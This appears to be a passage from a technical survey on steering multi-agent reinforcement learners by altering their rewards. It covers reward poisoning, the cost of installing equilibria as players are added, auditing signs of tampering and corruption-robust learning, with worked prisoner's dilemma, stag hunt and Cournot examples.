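A player who deviates in period $h$ and then returns to the target can gain at most $\Delta$ in each of the remaining $H-h$ periods by reaching better states. The penalty cancels this gain and subtracts another $\eta$, so the target action is better by at least $\eta$. The condition ensures that the penalty never makes a reward negative.

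The expected number of off-target actions is at most $n\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/\eta$, by the same regret argument as for the interior design. One player's deviation can change all $n$ players' rewards, by at most 1 each, so the expected play cost is at most $n^2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/\eta$.

The condition is hard to meet in long games. With ten periods, the target's first-period rewards must exceed $9\Delta$, and no reward exceeds 1, so all the original rewards must lie within 1/9 of each other. It is also stricter than necessary for some games, since a penalty of $\eta$ is enough in every period when actions don't affect the next state.

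Liu and Lai simulated learners running V-learning, a decentralized algorithm for Markov games, for ten million episodes. When the target was constant defection, the cost and the number of off-target actions both grew in proportion to the number of episodes. When the target was cooperation at the start and in X but defection in Y, both grew more slowly than that.

The second target was easy because it was already an equilibrium of the original game. Cooperation was dominant at the start and in X, so the designer only had to move the players in Y from mutual cooperation (reward 1) to mutual defection (reward 0.9). The comparison confirms the theory but doesn't test the method on a target that the players had a reason to leave.

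A party that can also override the players' actions escapes the limit whenever the target pays every player more than the minimum.

### Learning the players' rewards by paying them

A designer who doesn't know the players' rewards can learn about them from how the players respond to payments. If a prisoner keeps betraying when offered 0.9 for silence but stays silent when offered 1.1, betrayal must be worth about 1 more than silence. The designer can narrow this estimate by trying payments in between. This method reveals only the differences between rewards, which are enough to check whether a target is an equilibrium.

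No-regret learners complicate this because they take time to respond and may choose a worse action. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the designer chooses payments to minimize the player's total reward. They prove that the designer can learn every player's rewards to any precision in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. They then use this method to steer players in one-shot games without knowing the rewards in advance.

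Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend the idea to extensive-form games in which the designer sees only the path of play. Their designer learns the game, works out which equilibrium it prefers and steers the players there during the same run. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance from the target shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$. These rates match those for a designer who knows the game and the target from the start. Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt and on Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game.

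Before each round, the designer announces a label. The result depends on the unusual assumption that each player keeps a separate learning record for each label, rather than a single memory for all rounds. This lets the designer experiment under one label and steer under another without the experiments affecting what players do later.

### Not knowing how the players learn

Huang and colleagues study a designer who knows the game but not the players' learning rule. The players are Markovian, so their next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards, including any payments. Some common algorithms learn this way, as do people who react mainly to recent experience. The designer has a finite list of possible learning rules, which must include the true one, and can simulate all of them. It gets only one run with the real players and aims for them to have the desired policy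 at the end.

If the designer knows that the players use natural policy gradient, a standard method that shifts probability toward better-paying actions, Huang and colleagues prove that it can bring them as close as it likes to any target. It needs enough time and large enough payments, and the players must start with some probability on every action. In a one-shot game, a player with learning rate $\lambda$ changes its probabilities according to

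$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a)\,e^{\lambda A_t(a)},$$

where $A_t(a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the player's current average. The designer sets the payments so that $A_t(a)$ is proportional to $\ln(\pi^*(a)/\pi_t(a))$, apart from a constant. Actions that the player uses too rarely then look better than average, and each update moves the policy part of the way toward the target.

The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium, because only the final policy counts. But if it isn't one, the players may abandon it once the payments stop. Mutual hunting would last, since a player who deviates alone loses by it.

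In one experiment, the players in the stag hunt had random learning rates that averaged either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer didn't know which. Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for each case and a third that inferred the average from the players' behavior. The table gives the share of runs that ended close enough to the best outcome, followed by the average total payment over 500 steps:

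| Payment strategy | Slower learners (0.7) | Faster learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained for slower learners** | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| **Trained for faster learners** | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| **Infers the learning rate** | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumed that the agents learned fast usually failed. Wrongly assuming that they learned slowly still led to success, but the designer paid about 50% more than necessary. The third strategy cost about the same as the specialized strategy that matched the agents' learning speed, but it failed more often with slow learners.

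For longer lists of learning rules, the designer explores first and then acts on its best guess. In a test with ten players, each could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Two of the types learned more slowly when payments rose above a threshold, which was different for each, so the designer could not use small payments to tell them apart from the ordinary type. A strategy trained to identify the types was almost always right after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

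Huang and colleagues also tried a stag hunt on a grid, where the players were neural networks that had thousands of parameters and learned from images. The designer saw only their recent behavior. Without payments the players settled on hunting hares, but with payments they learned to hunt the stag together. The theorems don't cover this case, but the result suggests that steering doesn't require a small table of states or full knowledge of the players' policies.

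### Large populations with unknown dynamics

These methods become impractical with thousands of players. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) instead uses a mean-field game, which describes a large population of interchangeable agents by the share in each state taking each action. An agent's reward can depend on these shares, but its next state depends only on its own state and action. The designer wants the population's behavior to maximize some measure of usefulness. The designer doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities, but after each round it sees the population shares and the path of one random agent.

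The designer can steer the population toward a chosen policy $\pi$ without knowing the transitions. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of agents in state $s$ in a given period and $\mu(s,a)$ the share who are there and take action $a$. The shortfall of that action is

$$e(s,a)=\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(s,a).$$

If the agents have no rewards of their own, the designer's payment for each action is the action's shortfall minus the average shortfall in that state, weighted by $\pi$, plus a constant that keeps all payments nonnegative. Suppose drivers choose between two roads and the designer wants half of them on each. If 70% take road A, the shortfalls are −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so the designer pays 0.4 for taking B and nothing for taking A. If 51% take A, the payment for B is 0.02. The payments shrink to zero as the population approaches the target.

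The designer still has to learn which policy is best. It considers all the transition probabilities consistent with the data and chooses the policy that would do best under the most favorable ones. If that policy is worse than expected, data from the agents' behavior under it correct the estimate. The designer chooses a new policy only when the number of observations of some combination of period, state and action has doubled, so the number of policy changes grows logarithmically in $T$.

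Widmer and colleagues assume that agents have low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. Ordinary no-regret learning is not enough, because an agent could do well under one target and badly under the next and still have low regret over the whole run. With full feedback, simple algorithms can achieve adaptive regret of order $\sqrt T$. The total loss of usefulness, compared with the best policy that all agents could share, then grows like $T^{3/4}$. If the agents have no rewards of their own, the total payment per agent grows at the same rate, so the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

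If the agents have their own rewards, the designer estimates them and pays enough to cancel the differences between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, these baseline payments raise every reward to 1. An agent who earns 0.6 per period when playing the target equilibrium would receive about 0.4 per period for as long as the game lasts. Widmer and colleagues prove only that the payments beyond this baseline become negligible on average.

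The baseline can pay more than necessary. If the target were already an equilibrium, smaller payments might be enough to keep the population there, and the paper acknowledges that cheaper methods may exist. It contains no simulations, so it is unclear how many rounds a real population would need.

### Influence through one participant

Some parties cannot change rewards but control one of the agents. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes one agent's behavior while a second agent learns to respond to it. The attacker wants the second agent to adopt a target policy while changing the first agent's usual behavior as little as possible.

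In their example, the first agent chooses $a$ or $b$. The learner gets 1 for matching this choice, 0 for a mismatch and $r<1$ for doing nothing. The first agent normally chooses $a$, so the learner does too. An attacker who could change rewards would only have to raise $r$ above 1 to make the learner do nothing, but one who instead controls the first agent has to make its choice less predictable. However the first agent behaves, at least one of $a$ and $b$ earns the learner 0.5 or more on average, so doing nothing can be better by a margin $\iota$ only if $r\ge0.5+\iota$. With $r=0.7$, the attacker can achieve a margin of 0.1 by having the first agent choose $a$ 60% of the time, while with $r=0.5$ no behavior of the first agent makes doing nothing the learner's strictly best action.

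In games with many states, the first agent's behavior also affects which states the learner visits. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a target is achievable is NP-hard, whereas unlimited reward changes can always make the target optimal for a single learner. The theorem is about worst cases, and in their experiments, their proposed search methods found low-cost policies for the first agent.

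## How the cost grows with the number of players

To make silence dominant, a designer has to make it the better choice in four comparisons for two prisoners, and in 5,120 for ten prisoners facing the same choice. How quickly the cost grows depends mainly on what the designer pays for. In the worst case, the one-time cost of editing a dataset grows exponentially with the number of players $n$, while the known bounds on play cost grow like a low power of $n$.

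### Dominance gaps

In their paper on general-sum datasets, Wu and colleagues bound the cost of their linear program by measuring how far each comparison is from what the designer needs. For player $i$ and a combination $a_{-i}$ of the other players' actions, the dominance gap in a given state and period is

$$d_i(a_{-i})=\Big[\max_{a_i\neq a_i^*}\big\{\hat R_i(a_i,a_{-i})+\rho(a_i,a_{-i})\big\}-\hat R_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})+\rho(a_i^*,a_{-i})+\iota\Big]_+$$

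where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The gap is the amount by which the designer would have to raise the reward for the target action to put it ahead by $\iota$ in every plausible game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma dataset with half-widths of 0.25, each of the four gaps is 2.

Let $\Delta_h$ be the sum of the gaps in period $h$ over all states, all players and all combinations of the others' actions. If that period were the whole game, the lowest possible cost $C_h$ would satisfy

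$$N_{\min}\,\Delta_h\ \le\ C_h\ \le\ N_{\max}\,\Delta_h,$$

where $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any combination of state and joint action. The lower bound holds because closing a gap of $d$ means moving two averages by at least $d$ in total, and each average comes from at least $N_{\min}$ records. No reward appears in two gaps, so the designer can't close two with one change. The upper bound comes from raising the target reward by the full gap. If that would push the reward above $b$, the designer has to lower several alternatives instead, and Wu and colleagues add a correction to the gap for this.

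When every joint action has the same number of records, the two bounds are equal and the sum of the gaps gives the exact cost. The bounds are far apart when the data is uneven, as when experienced players repeat a few joint actions thousands of times and seldom try the rest.

### The game that costs the most to change

No reward can move by more than $2b$, and each state and period has $nA^n$ average rewards, so the cost of any achievable target satisfies

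$$0\ \le\ C\ \le\ N_{\max}\,H\,|S|\,n\,A^n\,2b.$$

The cost is zero if the target is already dominant by $\iota$ in every plausible game.

To see how close a real instance can come to the upper bound, Wu and colleagues construct a one-shot game in which every reward opposes the target. A player gets $-b$ for its target action and $b$ for anything else, whatever the others do. Every gap is then $2b+2\rho+\iota$, and each of the $n$ players has $A^{n-1}$ of them. Extending this to $H$ periods and $|S|$ identical states, with the next state always random, gives a dataset for which

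$$C\ \ge\ N\,H\,|S|\,n\,A^{n-1}\,(2b+2\rho+\iota),$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of visits to any combination.

With one state, one period, $N=10$, $A=2$, $b=1$ and $\rho=\iota=0.1$, the bracket equals 2.3. The minimum cost is 92 for two players, 1,840 for five and 117,760 for ten. The universal upper bounds are 160, 3,200 and 204,800. (A half-width of 0.1 is optimistic for ten records. With the illustrative formula $2/\sqrt N$ it takes 400, which would multiply all these figures by 40.)

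The lower bound for this one-shot game is the exact cost when there are two actions and equal counts. With more actions, the designer raises the target reward from $-b$ to $b$ and must also lower the reward of each of the $A-1$ other actions by $2\rho+\iota$, so with ten actions the factor rises from 2.3 to 2 + 9 × 0.3 = 4.7.

The cost can also grow exponentially in games where players gain less by deviating. If betrayal always earned 1 more than silence in a ten-player dilemma, each gap would be 1.3 instead of 2.3, and installing silence would still cost 66,560. Whether the growth is exponential depends on how many combinations of the others' actions leave a player with a reason to deviate.

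### What later periods add

For a general Markov game, Wu and colleagues relate the total cost to the costs of the separate periods:

$$C_H\ \le\ C\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}C_h+2b\,n\,H\,|S|\,N_{\max}+H^2\rho_{\max}\,|S|\,n\,A^n N_{\max}.$$

The lower bound includes only the last period because the designer can sometimes change earlier choices entirely through later rewards. The first extra term on the right is enough to cover the cost of moving every player's reward at the target to any value in the allowed range, in every state and period. The designer can then make the target equally valuable in all states, so no player gains by deviating to reach a better state. The last term covers uncertainty about later rewards, which grows as the designer works backward.

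Wu and colleagues conclude that several periods cost only slightly more than separate one-shot games when the half-widths are small, but the half-widths must be small compared with $1/H$. In the extreme game with two actions and $\rho=0.1$, the last term is about 43% of the separate costs for five periods and 87% for ten.

Uncertainty about transitions can also eliminate a saving. In the earlier two-period dilemma, the designer paid 900 instead of 1,200 by making state X more attractive, because the prisoners knew that mutual silence led there. Suppose the data also allowed a game in which every next state was equally likely whatever the players did. In that game, making X more attractive would give nobody a reason to stay silent. The designer has to succeed in every plausible game, so each period's own rewards would have to favor the target. Wu and colleagues prove that the total is then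 at least $\sum_h C_h$, which is 1,200 in the example.

### The cost per record

The exponential bound looks different next to the size of the dataset. Full coverage of a one-shot game with $N$ records of each joint action requires $N\,A^n$ records. Dividing the lower bound by this number, a step that Wu and colleagues don't take, gives a cost per record of

$$\frac{N\,n\,A^{n-1}(2b+2\rho+\iota)}{N\,A^n}=\frac{n\,(2b+2\rho+\iota)}{A}.$$

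Each record contains $n$ rewards, one for each player, so the cost per reward is $(2b+2\rho+\iota)/A$, which doesn't depend on $n$.

| Players | Records | Total cost | Cost per record | Cost per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 40 | 92 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| **5** | 320 | 1,840 | 5.75 | 1.15 |
| **10** | 10,240 | 117,760 | 11.5 | 1.15 |

The designer changes the average reward by 1.15, out of a possible 2, whether there are two players or ten. The total change grows exponentially with the number of players, because the dataset must cover every cell of the payoff table and the designer must convince the players in each one. Han and colleagues' algorithm for installing dominance also takes exponentially longer to run with more players, which they call unavoidable because the payoff table grows exponentially.

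A designer would probably run out of data before running out of budget. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, so a million records cannot include them all. Each joint action also needs enough records for the target to be achievable. With $b=1$, $\iota=0.1$ and a 5% chance of error, Wu and colleagues' condition on visits allows at most 14 players when a million records are spread evenly across the joint actions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* describes such uniform coverage as rarely possible in practice.

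### What a weaker equilibrium would save

Wu and colleagues attribute the exponential cost to how little they assume about the learners. The extreme game with ten players gives an idea of how much a designer could reduce the cost by assuming more.

Making the target a strict Nash equilibrium requires closing only ten gaps, at a cost of 230. But the players would still have another equilibrium in which nobody plays the target and everyone gets the maximum reward, so the lower cost is of little use unless something else leads them to the target.

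The designer could rule out that equilibrium with the kind of chain described earlier, in which each player prefers its target action once all the players before it play theirs. The number of gaps is 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023, and the cost is 23,529, about a fifth of the cost of dominance. The target is then the only equilibrium, and also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. But the number of gaps is $2^n-1$, so the cost roughly doubles with each added player. The designer also has to rely on the learners to follow the chain through all ten steps.

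### Why play cost grows more slowly

For the interior design in repeated play, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected play cost is of order

$$n^{1+1/p}\,T^{\alpha}.$$

The number $p\ge1$ sets how the changes to different players' rewards in one round combine into a single cost. With $p=1$ the designer adds them up, as in the play cost defined above, and the bound grows like $n^2$. In the limit of large $p$, only the largest change counts and the bound grows like $n$. One factor of $n$ comes from the regret argument, since each player may be off target in different rounds. The factor $n^{1/p}$ appears because the designer may have to change all $n$ rewards in a round when any player is off target.

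Suppose the players use EXP3.P and have two actions each, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the target gives every player a reward of 0. With $\rho=1$ and $p=1$, the bound on the total play cost is about $248\sqrt T$ for two players, $970\sqrt T$ for five and $3{,}450\sqrt T$ for ten. Going from two players to ten multiplies this bound by 14, but it multiplies the offline cost in the extreme game by 1,280.

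The guarantee takes longer to become useful when there are more players. The bound on the number of off-target rounds drops below the total number of rounds only after about 3,900 rounds with two players and about 30,000 with ten.

Much of the difference between the offline and online costs comes from which reward changes are counted. The designer may change most of the 10,240 entries in a ten-player table, but in any one round the players reach only ten of them, one per player. Ma and colleagues also mention a cost that counts the proposed changes to all joint actions, including those not played. If the designer incurred that cost in every round, the total cost of the interior design could grow exponentially with $n$ and would grow in proportion to $T$. Monderer and Tennenholtz's cost for a target, like the online cost, excludes unplayed outcomes. It is a sum of $n$ gains from deviating,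 so it is at most $2bn$ when rewards lie in $[-b,b]$.

The interior design also stays simple as players join, because each player's adjustment depends only on whether that player is on target and how many players are on target in total. With ten players, there are 20 possible adjustments instead of a separate one for each of 10,240 entries. The margin of $(1-1/n)\rho$ does not shrink as players join.

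The bounds for other rules grow with different powers of $n$. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the bound for Liu and Lai's fixed-range rule is $n^2R(T)/\eta$, where $R(T)$ is the bound on each player's regret. The factor is $n^2$ because one player's deviation can make the designer reset everyone's rewards. If the designer can also replace a deviating player's action with the target action, the other players' rewards don't need resetting, and the bound falls to $2nR(T)/R_{\min}$, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward any player receives under the target.

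A designer who can only replace actions does worse. In Liu and Lai's method for this case, each additional player who chooses the target action raises the probability of a good outcome by only $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of players. Each player's incentive to choose it therefore weakens as $n$ grows, and the cost bound is of order $n^3R(T)$.

These comparisons treat $R(T)$ as fixed, but it can depend heavily on the game. For EXP3.P it grows roughly like $\sqrt{TA\ln A}$, where $A$ counts only the player's own actions. In Liu and Lai's bound for V-learning, the part of the cost that comes from learning grows like $H^{5/2}$, so doubling the number of periods $H$ multiplies it by about 5.7, while the number of players appears only inside a logarithm. If a learner kept a separate estimate for every joint action, its regret bound could contain $A^n$, and the designer's cost bound would then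 be exponential in the number of players $n$.

### Games in which players affect only a few others

In many games, a player's reward depends on only a few other players. For example, a driver's delay depends on nearby cars, and a trader's profit may depend on a handful of partners. A learning algorithm that is given these dependencies doesn't need records of every joint action.

Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, measure this with the interaction rank. A player's reward has interaction rank $K$ if it is a sum of terms that each involve the player's own action and those of at most $K-1$ others. Games made up of two-player interactions have rank 2. Let $C$ be the factor by which a learned policy may use an action more often than it appears in the data. In a general game, the error from this mismatch can grow by $C^n$. With rank $K$, Zhan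 and colleagues prove that it grows by at most about

$$(2(n-1))^{2(K-1)}\,C^K.$$

For rank 2 and $C=2$, this is 1,296 for ten players, slightly worse than the general figure of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. For 20 players it is 5,776, while the general figure is more than a million. The result assumes that the players' actions in the data were independent, and extending it to Markov games requires decoupled transitions.

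Zhan and colleagues study learning, not reward changes, but the gap calculation suggests what such structure would do to the designer's cost. Suppose each player's reward depends on its own action and those of $k$ neighbors, and the learners know who the neighbors are. Each player then has $A^k$ gaps instead of $A^{n-1}$. With $N$ records of every combination within each neighborhood, reversing the extreme rewards costs

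$$N\,n\,A^{k}\,(2b+2\rho+\iota),$$

which grows only in proportion to $n$ if $k$ stays fixed. With two neighbors per player, the ten-player example costs 920 instead of 117,760, and 80 well-chosen records are enough. The cost per record is still 11.5.

The extreme game has even less interaction than this, because no player's reward depends on another player's action. Learners that used this fact would need only ten records of each of a player's two actions. Twenty joint records can provide these for every player, and the designer could then install the target at a cost of 230. So the cost in Wu and colleagues' lower bound is high because the learners estimate the reward of every joint action separately, even when the game is simple.

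A designer can count on this saving only if all the learners use the structure. If even one estimates the full table, the missing joint actions leave it uncertain, and the target may not be dominant in every game it considers plausible. The new rewards must also have the assumed structure, or the learners will fit rewards other than the ones the designer intended.

Recent work on offline learning offers other ways to avoid covering the full table, but none of these papers calculates a designer's cost. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Information* (2025), agents collect their own experience and share it with neighbors on a graph, but the analysis still assumes a joint dataset that covers every policy. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) proves an error bound that grows linearly with the number of agents that deviate from the recorded behavior, if the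 agents in the data acted independently.

Another approach covers only deviations from the target by one player at a time. The number of joint actions to cover then grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, as *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) explains. For ten players with two actions each, that is 11 joint actions instead of 1,024. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* points out that learners can't easily check this kind of coverage because they don't know the equilibrium in advance. The designer chose the target equilibrium, so it can check this.

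However, these 11 joint actions are enough only for a strict Nash equilibrium, and the number of records needed to collect them may still grow exponentially with the number of players. If the ten players chose their actions by tossing coins, each joint action would appear about once in 1,024 records, so seeing each one ten times would take roughly 10,000 records.

The table compares how the costs grow with $n$ when the number of actions, the records per combination, the margin and the regret bound stay fixed. The row for limited interaction comes from the calculation above, not from a published theorem.

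| Setting | Equilibrium | Cost measure | Growth in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded data, full payoff table** | Dominant-strategy | One-time cost, worst case | $nA^{n-1}$ |
| **The same, per record** | Dominant-strategy | One-time cost divided by records | $n$ |
| **Recorded data, $k$ neighbors per player** | Dominant-strategy | One-time cost, extreme rewards | $nA^k$ |
| **Promised payments in a known game** | Dominant-strategy | Payment at the target | At most $n$ |
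| **Repeated play, interior design** | Dominant-strategy | Play cost | At most $n^{1+1/p}$ |
| **Markov game, fixed reward range** | Dominant-strategy | Play cost | At most $n^2$ |
| **Markov game, actions also replaced** | Dominant-strategy | Play cost plus replaced actions | At most $n$ |

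## Detecting an installed equilibrium and limiting the damage

A designer who keeps the total change as small as possible leaves regular patterns in the rewards, and an auditor can look for them. The signs described here are deduced from the linear programs and don't come from a tested detection method. An auditor can use them as evidence that somebody may have altered a game, but not to judge whether the purpose was good or bad.

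### Gaps that equal the margin

The smallest reward change that installs the target action puts it ahead by exactly the margin $\iota$, because a larger lead would require a larger change. In the smallest-change version of the altered prisoner's dilemma, silence beats betrayal by exactly 0.5 for both players, whether the partner stays silent (−2 against −2.5) or betrays (−3.5 against −4).

Equal gaps are weak evidence of an installed equilibrium in this game because the original dilemma also had them, with betrayal ahead by exactly 1 in all four comparisons. They are more informative in recorded data, where noise in the average rewards usually makes the gaps differ. Suppose the recorded averages put betrayal ahead by 0.91, 0.96, 1.02 and 1.07. After the smallest change that installs silence, silence is ahead by 0.50 in every comparison. In a larger game, comparisons that already favored the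 target by more than $\iota$ can keep their original gaps, so the auditor would see many gaps at a single value, others scattered above it and none below.

The pattern is harder to see if the designer allowed for statistical uncertainty, because each gap then also includes the half-widths of two confidence intervals. With the illustrative half-width of $2/\sqrt N$ and a margin of 0.5, the gap is 0.9 between two averages of 100 records each and 1.3 between two averages of 25. The auditor has to guess the designer's formula for the half-widths and subtract them before the gaps all equal the margin.

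Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this sign to defend a single learner. They assume the attacker minimizes the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards. When an alternative is behind the target by exactly the margin, the learner infers that the target may originally have compared less favorably with that alternative, by an unknown amount. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over all the original rewards that could have led to the altered ones.

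For example, take a prisoner whose partner always stays silent, so that silence originally earns −2 and betrayal −1. With a margin of 0.5, this attacker would change the rewards to −1.25 for silence and −1.75 for betrayal. The defended learner's best policy is to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin. The attack raised one reward by as much as it lowered the other, so the coin toss earns −1.5 on average under both the altered and the original rewards. A learner without the defense would stay silent and earn −2 under the original rewards. But if the altered rewards had been the true ones, the coin toss would have earned an average of 0.25 less per round than silence.

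In Banihashem and colleagues' four-state example, the attacker's policy scores −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The paper's caption gives −0.42 as the score under the altered rewards, but its comparisons make sense only if the labels are swapped. The learner needs only an upper bound on the margin. The guarantee does not extend to games, where each player would also have to predict whether the others were using the defense.

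### Checking the suspected target in fresh play

Rewards at the ends of their range are another sign. When the original rewards strongly favor other actions over the target, the smallest change that installs the target can raise its rewards to the maximum $b$. An average can equal $b$ only if every record behind it equals $b$, so the auditor would find many records of the same joint action with no variation in reward. This pattern is not evidence of tampering in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where a win always gives the maximum reward.

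The auditor can learn more by replaying some joint actions and comparing the results with the records. A designer who steers repeated play leaves the target's own rewards unchanged if possible, so only the neighboring entries are wrong. In the altered dilemma, the recorded −2 for each of two silent prisoners is correct, but a prisoner who betrays a silent partner gets −1 in fresh play instead of the recorded −2.5.

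If rewards are noisy, the auditor has to repeat the test. Suppose each reward is always within 2 of its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor can use 53 replays to estimate the average to within 0.75 with 95% confidence, which is enough to tell −1 from −2.5.

The auditor can find the target by solving the suspect game. For a pure target in a one-shot game, the auditor then measures the payoffs for the target and for every deviation by one player, which make up only a small part of a large payoff table. If the target was not an equilibrium of the original game, at least one measurement must differ from the records, because these payoffs alone determine whether a joint action is a Nash equilibrium.

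If the target was already one of several equilibria, the designer may only have removed the others. Each player's rewards for deviating alone from the target can then all match the original ones. The designer has instead changed what the other players receive when one deviates, or the rewards for joint actions where several players deviate at once.

### How a designer can weaken the signs

The designer of the altered dilemma can hide the equal gaps by adding a random amount between 0 and 0.5 to each of the four. This raises the total change to the rewards only from 6 to 7 on average. Ma and colleagues' design for the same game, which changes the rewards more, already has unequal gaps.

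Keeping rewards away from the ends of their range can require a larger total change in rewards. In the extreme game from the cost calculations, with ten actions per player, the design with the smallest total change raises the target reward to the maximum of 1. Its changes add up to 4.7 for each combination of the other players' actions. If the target reward is raised only to 0.8, each of the nine alternatives must be lowered by 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the total rises by 34% to 6.3.

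If the target was not originally an equilibrium, measuring the rewards at the target and at every single-player deviation from it will reveal the tampering, however much the designer changes the rewards. The designer can alter the rewards at the target instead of those at the deviations, but at least one of the measured rewards must differ from its original value.

Mixed targets are harder to audit. Every mixed equilibrium has ties among the actions a player uses, so those ties are not suspicious, and only the unused actions can cluster at the margin. The changes may also be small. In the fair version of Morra, two entries moved from −3 to −2.86, and with the same noise as before, telling the two values apart would take about 6,000 replays.

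Statistical tests for changes over time can help detect some designs. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proposes one for a single learner with a fixed set of actions. The learner records each action's running average reward and raises an alarm if any action's averages vary more than chance would explain. The test detects effective attacks on standard algorithms with high probability.

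In a game, an action's average reward also drifts because opponents learn, so players looking for tampering would have to test each joint action separately. This test would detect Ma and colleagues' boundary design, because its rewards at the target change over time. It would not detect a designer who uses the same altered reward table from the first round.

Looking for unusual individual records may not work either. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, detectors based on reward scores found at most 8.6% of the altered preference pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. Flagging pairs at random at that same 5% rate would have found 5% of the altered ones.

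### Learning from partly corrupted data

Wu and colleagues suggested robust statistics as a defense for learners that train on recorded games. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) derives guarantees for such methods. The attacker inspects the dataset and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records with arbitrary data, including false states and actions. The learner uses regression that tolerates outliers, widens its confidence intervals to account for corruption, and then solves the game pessimistically for each player.

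Rewards and transitions in these games are linear in $d$ known features of the state and joint action. Nika and colleagues measure error as the total amount the two players could gain by deviating from the learned policy. They prove that no method can guarantee an error below order $Hd\varepsilon$. The factor $d$ reflects the attacker's ability to concentrate its changes. If a dataset covers 40 combinations of state and joint action equally, an attacker who alters 1% of all records can alter 40% of those for one combination.

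The guarantees depend on coverage. The table leaves out the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

| Coverage | What the attacker may alter | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Every feature direction, after corruption** | Everything | $H^2d\,\varepsilon$ |
| **An equilibrium and single-player deviations, after corruption** | Rewards and next states | $H^2d\,\varepsilon$ |
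| **An equilibrium and single-player deviations, before corruption only** | Everything | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |

Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% cuts the first two bounds to a quarter of their size but only halves the third. Nika and colleagues point out that learners without full coverage of the feature directions also need to know $\varepsilon$, since learning an equilibrium is otherwise impossible.

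These guarantees protect against a designer who can alter only some of the records. Suppose rewards in the dilemma must stay between −5 and −1, and the designer wants to lower the average for betraying a silent partner from −1 to −2.5. It could change 37.5% of those records from −1 to −5. A learner that used the median instead of the average would still estimate −1. If the designer instead lowered every record by 1.5, for the same total change, no method of averaging would recover the original. Wu and colleagues' designer can alter every record, so learners facing it would need fresh measurements or an untouched copy of the data.

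*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends the approach to games with any number $n$ of players, using data on which of two episodes each player preferred. The method estimates each player's rewards with a robust form of logistic regression and looks for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gains from deviating. The players' total possible gain from deviating grows almost in proportion to $n\varepsilon$ if the data cover all feature directions, and like $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ if they cover only an equilibrium and its single-player deviations.

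Both versions require impractical amounts of computation. A third version, which targets only a coarse correlated equilibrium, runs in quasi-polynomial time with the same $\sqrt\varepsilon$ dependence.

A small gain from deviating doesn't mean the learners reached the equilibrium they would have reached without corruption. Mutual hunting and mutual gathering are both exact equilibria of the stag hunt, so an attacker who moved the learners from one to the other would not violate any of these bounds.

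### Corrupting one player's observations

An attacker who interferes during play may need to target only one player. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies strongly monotone games, in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. A condition on the curvature of their rewards ensures that there is only one Nash equilibrium and that suitable learning algorithms converge to it. One example is Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

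The attacker picks a victim $k$ and a shift $z$. Let $B$ be the victim's true best response to the others' current actions $x_{-k}$. After each round, the attacker changes the reward that the victim sees to

$$\tilde R_k(x)=R_k(x_k+z,\,x_{-k})-R_k(B,\,x_{-k})+R_k(B-z,\,x_{-k}).$$

The first term makes the victim's best action appear to be $B-z$ instead of $B$. The other two terms don't depend on the victim's own action, and they make the altered reward equal the true one at $B-z$. The attacker's changes therefore shrink to zero as the victim learns this false best response.

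In Yao and colleagues' experiments, each firm's unit cost is 1 and the price is 10 minus 0.05 times total output. With five such firms, each would produce 30 at equilibrium and earn 45. If the attacker shifts one firm's apparent best response down by 10, that firm ends up producing about 13 and earning 22, while each of the others produces 33 and earns 56. The victim could earn 5 more by producing about 23, but it can't tell this from its observations. The attacker has to know the victim's reward function but not the other firms'.

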